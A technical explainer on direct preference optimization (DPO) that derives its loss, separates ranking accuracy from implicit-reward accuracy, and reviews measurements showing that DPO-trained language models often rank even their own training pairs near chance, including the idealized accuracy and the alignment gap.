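# Low preference ranking accuracy of DPO-trained policies on their own training pairs

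## How DPO works and two ways to score its rankings

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt. In each pair, raters preferred the chosen response to the rejected response. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed the method as a simpler route to the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which required a separate reward model and a reinforcement learning loop. DPO needs neither and instead trains on a fixed set of pairs, with a loss much like that of an ordinary classifier.

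A model trained with DPO often fails to give the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one, even on pairs from its own training data. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, found that most preference-tuned models of the time correctly ordered fewer than 60% of the pairs in common datasets. This is largely because the DPO loss measures change relative to the model that training started from. Training can therefore raise the chosen response's probability a lot relative to the rejected one's and still leave it lower.

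Developers still use DPO, although newer methods exist. In *Lecture 6* of an online course on post-training, Nathan Lambert lists Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 among the open models of 2025 whose developers used it, and says it can produce a solid model, though not the best one.

### Preference pairs and the probability of a response

NVIDIA's guide to its training library, *Direct Preference Optimization in NeMo RL*, gives a toy example in which the prompt asks for the capital of Germany, the chosen response names Berlin and the rejected one names Munich. Real pairs are rarely so clear-cut. In Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, which Rafailov and colleagues used, each of 170,000 dialogues ends with two model-written replies and a label for the one that a person preferred. Several raters may disagree about such a pair, but most datasets either rely on a single rater or publish only the majority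 verdict, as Chen and colleagues note, so their labels don't show how close the call was.

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{|y|}\pi(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

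Here $\pi$ is the policy, the usual name for the model seen as a probability distribution over responses. To score an existing response, one feeds the prompt and the response through the model and multiplies the probabilities it gives to the response's tokens, so the model does not have to generate the response itself.

A product of a hundred numbers below one is tiny, so practitioners work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. A log-probability of -120, or a probability of roughly $10^{-52}$, is normal for a response of a hundred tokens, since it averages -1.2 per token, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.3. Each extra token can only lower the sum, so long responses tend to have lower log-probabilities than short ones, regardless of quality.

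### The objective behind DPO

Preference training usually comes after supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good example responses. A frozen copy of the fine-tuned model serves as the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and the policy starts out identical to it. Where no fine-tuned model was available, Rafailov and colleagues made one by fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone. Chen and colleagues point out that even this fine-tuning teaches the model nothing about the relative quality of two responses. The reference model may well therefore give the rejected response of a pair the higher probability.

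To get from labels to a training signal, one needs an account of where the labels come from. DPO's derivation uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons that dates from 1952. It posits a hidden reward for every response and makes the probability that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ depend on the difference between their rewards, $r_1$ and $r_2$:

$$\Pr(y_1\succ y_2)=\sigma(r_1-r_2)$$

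Here $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. When two responses have equal rewards, each is preferred with probability 50%. A reward advantage of 1 raises a response's probability to 73%, and an advantage of 3 raises it to 95%. Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change these probabilities.

This assumption about people can fail. If raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no assignment of rewards reproduces their preferences. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* that even preferences with a consistent order can violate the model, and that a larger network does not remove the resulting error.

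RLHF first fits a reward model $r$ to the pairs under the Bradley-Terry assumption. It then searches for the policy that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average reward of the policy's responses. The second penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference model, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over responses drawn from the policy. Beta sets the strength of this penalty. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for it. The reward model is accurate only on text like its training data, and without a penalty the policy can collapse onto a few high-reward answers.

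This problem has an exact solution on paper. Writing the KL divergence as an average and dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximization into minimizing

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{h(x,y)}\right],\qquad h(x,y)=e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

The denominator is the reference model's distribution reweighted by reward. Its values do not sum to one over all responses, but dividing by their sum, $Z(x)$, makes a proper distribution out of them. Up to a constant, the expression is then the KL divergence between the policy and that distribution. A KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions coincide, so the best policy is

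$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The optimal policy scales the reference model's probabilities up or down according to reward, and the scaling is sharper when beta is smaller. Its ranking of responses therefore depends on the reference model as well as the reward.

### The DPO loss in two forms

The formula is of little direct use for a language model, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues got around this by solving the formula for the reward:

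$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. The term with $Z(x)$ is the same for both responses, so it cancels. What remains is a preference probability that involves nothing but the policy and the reference model. Replacing $\pi^*$ with the policy under training, $\pi_\theta$, and looking for the parameters that make the observed labels most probable gives the DPO loss. For one pair with chosen response $y_w$ and rejected response $y_l$, it is

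$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w)-\hat r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \hat r(x,y)=\beta\,\big[\ell_\theta(y)-\ell_{\text{ref}}(y)\big]$$

Here $\ell_\theta(y)$ and $\ell_{\text{ref}}(y)$ are the log-probabilities that the policy and the reference model give to the response $y$, so their difference is $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$.

The quantity $\hat r$ is the implicit reward, and the difference between the two implicit rewards is the reward margin. The implicit reward measures how much a response's probability has changed from the reference model's, so it is zero for every response when training starts, positive for a response that has become more likely, and negative for one that has become less likely.

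Regrouping the same four log-probabilities gives the second form, which Chen and colleagues use in their analysis:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\ell_\theta(y_w)-\ell_\theta(y_l)+c]\big),\qquad c=\ell_{\text{ref}}(y_l)-\ell_{\text{ref}}(y_w)$$

The difference $\ell_\theta(y_w)-\ell_\theta(y_l)$ is the policy's log-ratio, which is positive exactly when the policy gives the chosen response the higher probability. The constant $c$ is the reference gap, which is the reference model's log-probability for the rejected response minus its log-probability for the chosen one. It is positive when the reference model ranks the pair wrongly, and it doesn't change during training because the reference model is frozen. The code samples from Rafailov and colleagues and from Lambert group the terms the same way, computing the loss from the policy's log-ratio minus the reference model's.

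The gradient of the loss shows what an update does to a pair:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}=-\beta\,\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_l)-\hat r(x,y_w)\big)\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

The bracketed term raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The factor in front of it is a weight between 0 and 1, which is larger when the implicit rewards put the pair in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could cause the model to degenerate. The weight responds to the order of the implicit rewards and does not separately account for which response is more probable. The loss also has no term for the absolute level of either probability. As Lambert points out, the loss can fall while both responses become less probable, provided the rejected one's probability falls faster.

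### Ranking accuracy and implicit-reward accuracy

The two groupings suggest two ways to score a pair.

Ranking accuracy, in the definition of Chen and colleagues, is the share of pairs for which

$$\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\ge\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$$

Implicit-reward accuracy is the share for which

$$\hat r(x,y_w)>\hat r(x,y_l)$$

The first condition holds when the policy's log-ratio is at least 0, and the second holds when it is above $-c$. If the reference model gives both responses the same probability, $c$ is zero and the conditions differ only on ties. Otherwise, only one of them holds when the log-ratio is between 0 and $-c$.

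Suppose the reference model gives the chosen response a log-probability of -120 and the rejected response -110. The reference gap is 10, so the rejected response starts out about 22,000 times as probable as the chosen one. Beta is 0.1, the default of Rafailov and colleagues. Before the first update, the policy equals the reference model, so the margin is 0 and the loss is $\log 2$, or 0.693, as it is for every pair regardless of how the reference model ranks it. After some training, the policy gives the chosen response -121 and the rejected response -115.

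| | Chosen | Rejected | Chosen minus rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference log-probability | -120 | -110 | -10 |
| Policy log-probability | -121 | -115 | -6 |
| Change | -1 | -5 | +4 |
| Implicit reward (beta 0.1) | -0.1 | -0.5 | +0.4 |

The reward margin is now 0.4 and the loss has fallen to $-\log\sigma(0.4)$, or 0.513. Read as a classifier, the model gives a 60% probability that raters prefer the chosen response, so the pair counts as correct for implicit-reward accuracy. It still counts as wrong for ranking accuracy, because the policy's log-ratio is -6, which makes the rejected response about 400 times as probable as the chosen one. The reference gap determines how far the loss would have to fall to reverse that order. The pair's weight in the gradient has already dropped from 0.5 to 0.4.

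The two measures can also disagree in the other direction. Suppose the reference model had ranked the pair correctly, with log-probabilities of -110 for the chosen response and -120 for the rejected one, and training had moved the policy to -112 and -120. The policy would still rank the chosen response well ahead, but the implicit rewards would be -0.2 for the chosen response and 0 for the rejected one, which the relative measure counts as a mistake. A positive margin can accompany a wrong ranking only on pairs that the reference model ranked incorrectly. As a sanity check, Chen and colleagues prove a version of this, in which a correct reference ranking and a loss of 0.6 or less guarantee that the policy ranks the pair correctly. However, the reference model ranks many pairs incorrectly.

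Wills and colleagues study implicit-reward accuracy under the name of contextual preference accuracy, giving half credit for ties. They describe it as a measure of how often the policy has raised the probability of the preferred response relative to the other one, compared with the reference model. They also prove that the DPO loss controls it. If $P$ is this accuracy, $\mathcal{L}$ the expected loss over the whole population of pairs, and a star marks the best value that any predictor could attain, then

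$$P^*-P\le\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{\mathcal{L}-\mathcal{L}^*}$$

Minimizing the DPO loss pushes implicit-reward accuracy towards its maximum. The bound does not apply to ranking accuracy, and Wills and colleagues state that a favorable change in the ratio does not make the preferred response more probable than the other.

The right metric depends on how the model is used. Implicit-reward accuracy is the right test for someone who wants the DPO model to judge other texts, since they can compute its implicit rewards. Chen and colleagues consider ranking accuracy more important in practice because users sample responses from the policy itself, without dividing its probabilities by those of a reference model. They use ranking accuracy to study what preference training does and do not propose it as a measure of model quality.

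Chosen responses are usually longer, which lowers their summed log-probability, so a policy can rank a pair incorrectly because of length alone. The common remedy is to divide each log-probability by the number of tokens and compare the averages. If the chosen response in the example had 110 tokens and the rejected one 100, the policy's averages would be -1.10 and -1.15, and the length-normalized ranking would be correct. Researchers disagree about which version is more informative. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, treat the average log-probability as a close approximation of the quantity that guides generation. Chen and colleagues report both versions but doubt that the normalized accuracy means much in practice, since it is unclear how one would sample from a length-normalized distribution. Even with normalization, Meng and colleagues note, a policy trained with DPO can order the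 implicit rewards correctly and still order the average log-probabilities incorrectly.

### What training logs report

Someone who runs DPO with a standard library sees implicit-reward accuracy. *DPO Trainer*, the documentation for DPO in Hugging Face's TRL library, lists four reward metrics. Two are the average implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses, and `rewards/margins` is the average difference between them. The fourth, `rewards/accuracies`, is the proportion of examples in which the chosen response has the higher implicit reward. By default, the reference model is the policy before DPO training.

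For the example pair, the log would therefore show a margin of 0.4 and an accuracy of 1. TRL also logs average log-probabilities for chosen and for rejected responses, but these don't reveal the ranking accuracy either, because an average over many pairs gives little information about how many are in the right order. Computing the ranking accuracy would take almost no extra computation, since the trainer already has the policy's log-probabilities for both responses in every pair and would only need to compare them without the reference terms.

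Hugging Face and NVIDIA both word their definitions carefully. NVIDIA describes the aim of DPO as raising the chosen response's probability and lowering the rejected response's, relative to a frozen reference model. Other documentation is less precise. AReaL's *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)*, an April 2026 page for another training library, says a positive reward margin indicates that the model "correctly prefers the chosen response". Thinking Machines' *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)*, part of the documentation for its Tinker training service, describes the logged accuracy as "how often the model prefers the chosen response". Both phrases are defensible if "prefers" refers to the implicit reward, but a reader who takes them to mean that the model is more likely to produce the chosen response will be wrong about every pair like the one in the example. A second Tinker page avoids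 the ambiguity by calling the same metric the accuracy of the implicit reward model.

### From a relative gain to an absolute order

Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO with the intuition that its update "increases the relative log probability of preferred to dispreferred responses". This increase doesn't guarantee that the preferred response becomes the more likely one. In the example pair, the chosen response's log-probability relative to the rejected one's rose from -10 to -6, so the rejected response is still more likely.

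DPO optimizes the reward margin, which can grow without correcting the policy's ranking of a pair that the reference model starts with in the wrong order. Readers could easily take the sentence from the DPO paper to promise a correct ranking eventually, since the gradient raises the likelihood of one response and lowers that of the other. According to Chen and colleagues, the designers of several other alignment methods, including SLiC and RRHF, explicitly wanted models to assign higher likelihood to better responses. In 2024 they called this the conventional wisdom about preference learning and quoted the DPO paper's sentence as its most prominent expression. They sometimes use similar wording themselves, for example when they write that DPO directly optimizes for ranking accuracy.

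## How often trained models rank preference pairs correctly

The broadest survey of ranking accuracy, by Chen and colleagues in 2024, covered open models with up to about 7 billion parameters. Their tables list 14 models (16 according to their text), four of which had preference training. Zephyr 7B DPO and Tulu 2 DPO 7B were trained with DPO, and Llama 2 7B Chat and Gemma 7B IT with RLHF. The other ten are base models, such as GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, and models fine-tuned only to follow instructions. Chen and colleagues measured ranking accuracy on 1,000 random examples from each of six preference datasets, once with raw probabilities and once with length-normalized ones.

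The labels in the six datasets come from different sources. Crowdworkers labeled the Helpful and Harmless dataset (HH-RLHF), and the survey used its helpfulness part. Several people judged each pair in Alpaca Farm's validation set. Preferences in StackExchange Preferences and Stanford Human Preferences (SHP) are inferred largely from votes on Stack Exchange and Reddit answers. GPT-4 rated the four model-written responses to each prompt in UltraFeedback. Synthetic Instruct GPT-J Pairwise consists of synthetic queries with pairs of model-written answers.

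### Released models before and after DPO

Random guessing would rank 50% of pairs correctly. On the HH-RLHF training split, the 14 models ranked 52.6% to 55.6% of pairs correctly with length normalization and 46.0% to 47.0% without it. On the test split, they ranked 49.5% to 52.9% correctly with length normalization and 45.5% to 46.7% without it.

These ranges include models with and without preference training, so they suggest that the training made little difference. Zephyr and Tulu 2 allow a more direct comparison because the survey covers each model before and after DPO. The table gives their ranking accuracy in percent, with the score before DPO first.

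| Dataset | Zephyr 7B, normalized | Zephyr 7B, raw | Tulu 2 7B, normalized | Tulu 2 7B, raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, training split | 55.6 → 55.4 | 46.2 → 46.5 | 54.6 → 54.0 | 46.3 → 46.2 |
| HH-RLHF, test split | 49.5 → 50.9 | 46.2 → 46.5 | 51.8 → 51.4 | 46.7 → 46.1 |
| SHP, training split | 57.6 → 56.7 | 35.3 → 35.2 | 59.3 → 59.3 | 35.3 → 35.3 |
| SHP, test split | 43.9 → 42.5 | 23.5 → 23.4 | 44.4 → 45.3 | 23.4 → 23.4 |
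| Alpaca Farm, without ties | 54.5 → 54.3 | 41.5 → 42.1 | 53.2 → 53.4 | 41.9 → 42.1 |
| Synthetic Instruct GPT-J | 94.3 → 95.1 | 78.9 → 79.6 | 94.3 → 94.4 | 77.8 → 77.7 |
| StackExchange (exact order) | 32.2 → 33.0 | 22.3 → 22.3 | 32.8 → 32.5 | 22.4 → 22.1 |
| UltraFeedback (exact order) | 2.7 → 3.5 | 1.5 → 1.8 | 2.9 → 2.7 | 1.3 → 1.6 |

Ranking accuracy rose in 14 of the 32 comparisons, fell in 14 and stayed the same in four. The largest change was 1.4 percentage points. With 1,000 pairs, sampling error alone can shift a score near 50% by about three points either way, so none of these changes is large enough to count as an effect of DPO. Sampling error could hide a real effect of about a point, but one would then expect most of the changes to be in the same direction, and they were evenly split.

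The effect of RLHF is harder to isolate because Llama 2 7B Chat and Gemma 7B IT differ from their base models by all of their post-training, not just RLHF. The result for Llama 2 is much the same. On HH-RLHF training pairs, its normalized accuracy went from 53.8% to 54.1% and its raw accuracy stayed at 46.3%. Gemma's normalized accuracy on Synthetic Instruct GPT-J fell from 93.1% to 56.6%, while every other model in the survey scored above 80% on that dataset.

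Synthetic Instruct GPT-J is the only dataset on which most models do well. Preference training can't be the reason, because the base version of Llama 2 7B scored 93.6% and even GPT-2 scored 81.5%. Ordinary language models evidently already assign higher probability to the chosen answers in this dataset than to the rejected ones. The accuracies of 94% here also show that Chen and colleagues did not make a mistake in computing probabilities that pushed every score towards 50%.

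They also tried fine-tuning several base models on the chosen responses of the preference data. This did not increase ranking accuracy significantly either.

### Length, chance and ties

Several scores in the table are below 50%, mostly because of response length rather than a preference for worse responses. Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, report that chosen responses in HH-RLHF average 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7, with medians of 57 and 51. In the running example, the reference model's log-probabilities average about -1.1 per token. At that rate, the roughly four extra tokens in an average chosen response lower its log-probability by more than 4, making it about 70 times less probable than an equally good response of the average rejected length.

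A model that gave every token the same probability would rank a pair correctly whenever the chosen response was shorter, so its raw accuracy would equal the share of such pairs in the dataset. The models in the survey seem to behave much like this. On the HH-RLHF test split, GPT-2 has a raw accuracy of 46.0%, and Mistral 7B, a far more capable model, has 45.8%. On the SHP test split, all 14 models score between 23% and 25%. That such different models score so similarly suggests that raw accuracy reflects the response lengths in each dataset more than anything the models have learned about quality.

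Length normalization is a partial remedy at best, because it can introduce a bias in the other direction. Meng and colleagues measured the rank correlation (from -1 to 1) between a response's length and its average log-probability per token. On held-out responses, it was 0.59 for a model trained with DPO and 0.34 for one trained with their own method, SimPO. They describe the fine-tuned model from which training started as similar to the SimPO model. Longer responses therefore tend to have higher averages, possibly because later tokens have more context and are easier to predict. When the chosen response is usually the longer one, normalizing can raise the score for reasons that also have little to do with quality.

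On the SHP training split, Zephyr 7B DPO ranks 35.2% of pairs correctly by raw probability and 56.7% after length normalization. Neither figure can be taken as the model's true accuracy. A cleaner test would use only pairs whose two responses have the same length, but the survey doesn't report results for those pairs.

Either version of the metric can also miss a real improvement. In the running example, the chosen response has 110 tokens and the rejected one has 100. The normalized ranking is correct both before training, when the averages are -1.09 and -1.10, and after it. The raw ranking is wrong both times. Neither count changes, even though DPO moved the pair by 4 units of log-probability in the right direction. Ranking accuracy can therefore stay flat while the model learns a good deal, as long as few pairs switch from the wrong order to the correct one.

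The UltraFeedback scores of 1% to 4% are low for a different reason. Each prompt comes with four responses, and Chen and colleagues counted an example as correct only if the model ranked all four in exactly the right order. Four responses have 24 possible orders, so a random guess is right about 4.2% of the time. A model that swaps two neighboring responses gets five of the six pairwise comparisons right but no credit for the prompt.

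The models nevertheless ranked pairs less accurately than chance on UltraFeedback, scoring 1.2% to 1.8% by raw probability and 2.1% to 3.5% after normalization. Length could explain the raw scores if GPT-4 tended to rate longer responses more highly, but it does not obviously explain the normalized scores, and their cause is unclear.

The StackExchange figures are also based on exact order. The chance level varies with the number of answers to a question, from one in two for two answers to one in six for three. An accuracy of 33% on this dataset therefore shouldn't be compared with a 50% chance level, and the UltraFeedback and StackExchange figures shouldn't be averaged with the others.

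Ties are a smaller problem that affects Alpaca Farm in this survey. When its raters split evenly, neither response is the chosen one. The table excludes these pairs. Chen and colleagues also report accuracy with ties included, counting a tie as correct if the model gives the two responses probabilities within 0.01 of each other. Including ties lowers Zephyr 7B DPO's accuracy from 54.3% to 42.3% with normalization, and from 42.1% to 36.4% without it.

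These lower scores are hard to interpret. The raw probability of almost any full-length response is far below 0.01, so the stated rule should count nearly every tie as correct and raise the raw scores, but the reported scores fell. The normalized score for Gemma 7B IT with ties is also given as 15.8% in one table and 41% in another. The scores without ties are safer to use.

### Pairs that a model had trained on

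The "HH-RLHF training pairs" are the pairs that the dataset's creators set aside for training, and a model in the survey may never have seen them. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that many of the models have no documented training data, so they could not say which of the datasets, if any, a given model had trained on.

Meng and colleagues, who reused Zephyr's recipe, describe it as supervised fine-tuning on a set of conversations called UltraChat, followed by preference training on UltraFeedback. The recipe does not include HH-RLHF, so Zephyr's score of 55.4% on that dataset is evidence about whether DPO on one dataset improves rankings on another, but not about whether DPO teaches a model the rankings in its own training data.

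A gap between a model's accuracy on the training and test splits of a dataset doesn't show that the model trained on that dataset. With length normalization, Zephyr 7B DPO scores 56.7% on the SHP training split and 42.5% on the test split, which could suggest memorization. But GPT-2, which came out three years before SHP, has an even larger gap, scoring 56.9% and 40.6%. The two splits evidently differ in some way that affects accuracy whether or not a model trained on SHP.

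Zephyr on UltraFeedback is therefore the clearest case in the survey of a released model tested on its own training data. After DPO, it ranked the responses correctly for 3.5% of prompts by normalized probability, up from 2.7%, and for 1.8% by raw probability, up from 1.5%. These gains are small, but the test fits the training poorly because DPO trains on pairs and the test requires the complete order of four responses. A model could have learned to rank every training pair correctly and still do badly on the test if those pairs did not determine the full order.

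The survey therefore has no ordinary pairwise accuracy for Zephyr on its own training pairs. Chen and colleagues do not document the preference data behind the other three preference-tuned models, so those models' scores can't be taken as accuracy on training pairs either. Most of the survey supports the more limited conclusion that the released DPO models rank the pairs in common preference datasets no better than the models they started from. The paper's evidence on a model's own training pairs comes mainly from models the researchers trained themselves, in which DPO also rarely corrected a wrong ranking.

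As part of their argument for SimPO in 2024, Meng and colleagues trained a model with DPO and then checked how it ranked the triples it had trained on, each made up of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. The chosen response had the higher average log-probability in only about 50% of the triples, which is the chance level. By default, their analyses use Mistral 7B, fine-tuned on UltraChat and then trained on UltraFeedback, which is Zephyr's recipe. This is close to the test that the survey could not provide, since it uses the same kind of model and checks it on its own training data.

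It is unclear exactly what this figure measures, because it has been described in three ways. Meng and colleagues first describe it as the share of all training triples that the model ranks correctly. Later they say that the model misranked almost half of the triples whose implicit rewards were in the right order, which is a share of a smaller group. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) cites it as the rate at which the orderings by average log-probability and by implicit reward agree. These are different quantities, although all of them would be near 50% if average log-probability were unrelated to both the labels and the implicit rewards.

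On any of these readings, the trained model's average log-probabilities poorly predicted the preferences in its own training data. The check is limited to length-normalized scores. It also measures the model only after DPO, so it can't show whether training improved the ranking a little or left it unchanged.

### Measurements from 2026

The few newer measurements are of models that were no longer new when tested. The two most useful, both from 2026, use Llama 3 8B, which Meta released in 2024.

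Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3 8B on UltraChat and trained it with DPO on UltraFeedback, as a baseline for their own modified loss. At the end of training, its ranking accuracy by raw probability on evaluation pairs was 55.9%. This is higher than the raw scores in the 2024 survey, most of which were below 50%. The difference can't be attributed entirely to the newer model, because the survey's raw scores for ordinary pairs come from other datasets and raw accuracy depends heavily on response length. The 55.9% figure also comes from a single run.

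They also measured how often three versions of Llama 3 8B would misrank pairs from the UltraFeedback training split if used as the reference model. The best version had already been trained with SimPO, which optimizes average log-probabilities directly and uses no reference model. It still ranked about 45% of the pairs incorrectly by raw probability. The base model and the fine-tuned model were wrong more often, so they must have ranked fewer than about 55% correctly.

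The fine-tuned model is the natural starting point for DPO. If it ranked evaluation pairs about as accurately as training pairs, the 55.9% after DPO was an improvement. The size of the improvement is unclear because Yuan and colleagues do not give the fine-tuned model's exact accuracy, and its figure comes from training pairs while the DPO figure comes from evaluation pairs.

In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 8B. They calculated that even the best policy under the RLHF objective would rank 45.5% of the training pairs incorrectly. This can only happen to pairs that the reference model also ranks incorrectly, so the reference model's ranking accuracy was at most 54.5%.

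Their pairs come from a dataset published with SimPO. Unlike in the survey, the instruction-tuned model itself wrote the responses to each prompt, and a separate reward model picked the best and the worst. Even on its own writing, the model's probabilities ranked the better response higher only slightly more often than chance. Unfamiliar text could have explained the low accuracies of 2024, because those models were scoring responses that people or other models had written, but it doesn't explain this result.

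In a second experiment, Yang and colleagues deliberately weakened the model before running DPO. They fine-tuned it on the rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data, and the resulting reference models ranked between 53.2% and 60.1% of the pairs incorrectly. The researchers then ran DPO on the rest of the data with the original labels. Many training pairs improved relative to the reference model but then stalled just short of the correct order. This is direct evidence of how a newer model than those in the survey ranks its own training pairs, although it comes from weakened reference models.

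Accuracy on training pairs also depends partly on how long the model trains. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports training GPT-2 Medium on 100 pairs from HH-RLHF for 1,000 epochs, or passes through the data. After the first epoch, the average log-probability was -247.2 for chosen responses and -258.9 for rejected ones, a difference of 11.7. The difference grew to 54.0 after 100 epochs and 128.6 after 1,000.

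DPO training can evidently push the two responses very far apart if it repeats the same few pairs often enough. Yuan and colleagues, by contrast, trained for a single epoch on about 61,000 examples. The GPT-2 figures are averages over all 100 pairs, and the average difference already favored the chosen responses after the first epoch. A minority of pairs with very large differences could account for much of the later growth, so the averages don't show how many pairs the model ranked correctly at the end.

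## The ranking accuracy an optimal policy would reach

A policy trained with DPO may misrank a pair because training stopped short of the best policy under the DPO objective. The best policy can also misrank the pair, because the objective keeps it close to a reference model that often misranks the pair to begin with. Chen and colleagues used a formula for the best policy to separate these two causes. They call that policy's ranking accuracy the idealized ranking accuracy, and they call the difference between it and a model's actual ranking accuracy the alignment gap.

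### The formula for the optimal ratio

The optimal policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and divides by $Z(x)$. In the ratio of two responses to the same prompt, $Z(x)$ cancels:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\;e^{\,(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))/\beta}$$

Let $\alpha$ be the true share of raters who prefer the chosen response. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward difference is the logarithm of the preference odds, $\log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$. Substituting this gives the formula:

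$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The DPO loss leads to the same result without the detour through rewards. If a share $\alpha$ of the labels favors the chosen response, the expected loss for the pair is $-\alpha\log\sigma(m)-(1-\alpha)\log\sigma(-m)$, where $m$ is the reward margin. Its minimum is where $\sigma(m)=\alpha$, so the best policy's implicit rewards predict exactly the share of raters who prefer the chosen response. The margin is beta times the sum of the policy's log-ratio and the reference gap $c$, which gives

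$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}-c$$

The policy starts with a log-ratio of $-c$, and optimal training shifts it by the log-odds of $\alpha$ divided by $\beta$. The optimal policy therefore ranks the pair correctly only if this shift is larger than $c$, which means $\alpha>\sigma(\beta c)$.

In the running example, the reference gap is 10 and beta is 0.1. If 75% of raters prefer the chosen response, the odds are 3 to 1 and the shift is $\log 3/0.1$, or about 11 nats (a nat is one unit of natural log-probability, a factor of about 2.7). The log-ratio rises from -10 to about +1, and the chosen response becomes 2.7 times as probable as the rejected one. If only 70% prefer it, the shift is about 8.5 nats and the log-ratio rises only to about -1.5. The rejected response is still 4.6 times as probable as the chosen one, even though no policy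 could achieve a lower expected loss on the pair.

In this example, the optimal policy ranks the pair correctly only if more than 73.1% of raters prefer the chosen response. The table shows how this threshold changes with beta and the reference gap.

| Reference gap | Beta 0.01 | Beta 0.1 | Beta 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 nat | 50.2% | 52.5% | 73.1% |
| 10 nats | 52.5% | 73.1% | 99.995% |
| 50 nats | 62.2% | 99.3% | practically 100% |

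The idealized ranking accuracy is the share of pairs in a dataset that meet this condition:

$$\mathcal{R}^*=\mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{1}\left\{\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}>c\right\}\right]$$

If the chosen response is the one most raters preferred, the shift is always toward it. The optimal policy therefore ranks at least as many pairs correctly as the reference model, apart from exact ties. Its accuracy is roughly the reference model's when beta is very large and close to 100% when beta is very small.

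A tiny beta is not a practical fix, however. The formula describes where training would end with perfect optimization, and a small beta can make that endpoint harder to reach because beta also multiplies the gradient. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with plain gradient descent at a fixed learning rate. The policy ended farthest from the reference model at a beta of 0.002, with a KL divergence of 0.83 per token, compared with 0.54 at 0.01, and it barely moved at the smallest setting, 0.0005. Adaptive optimizers such as AdamW partly hide this effect.

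### The alignment gap in four released models

Computing the idealized accuracy requires the share of raters who preferred each response, which most preference datasets do not include. Chen and colleagues therefore used the validation pairs of Alpaca Farm, where four raters voted on each pair. When all four raters agreed, the formula would divide by zero, so Chen and colleagues gave the losing response a share of 0.001. They often did not know which beta a model's developers had used, so they tried five values (0.01, 0.1, 1, 5 and 10) and reported the lowest, median and highest result.

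The table gives the results for pairs without ties, in percent, and the gap between measured and median idealized accuracy, in percentage points.

| Model | Scoring | Measured | Idealized (lowest / median / highest) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B DPO | normalized | 54 | 86 / 98 / 100 | 44 |
| Zephyr 7B DPO | raw | 42 | 90 / 99 / 100 | 57 |
| Tulu 2 DPO 7B | normalized | 53 | 87 / 97 / 100 | 44 |
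| Tulu 2 DPO 7B | raw | 42 | 91 / 99 / 100 | 57 |
| Gemma 7B IT | normalized | 54 | 73 / 73 / 97 | 19 |
| Gemma 7B IT | raw | 40 | 67 / 93 / 100 | 53 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | normalized | 53 | 87 / 97 / 100 | 44 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | raw | 40 | 91 / 99 / 100 | 59 |

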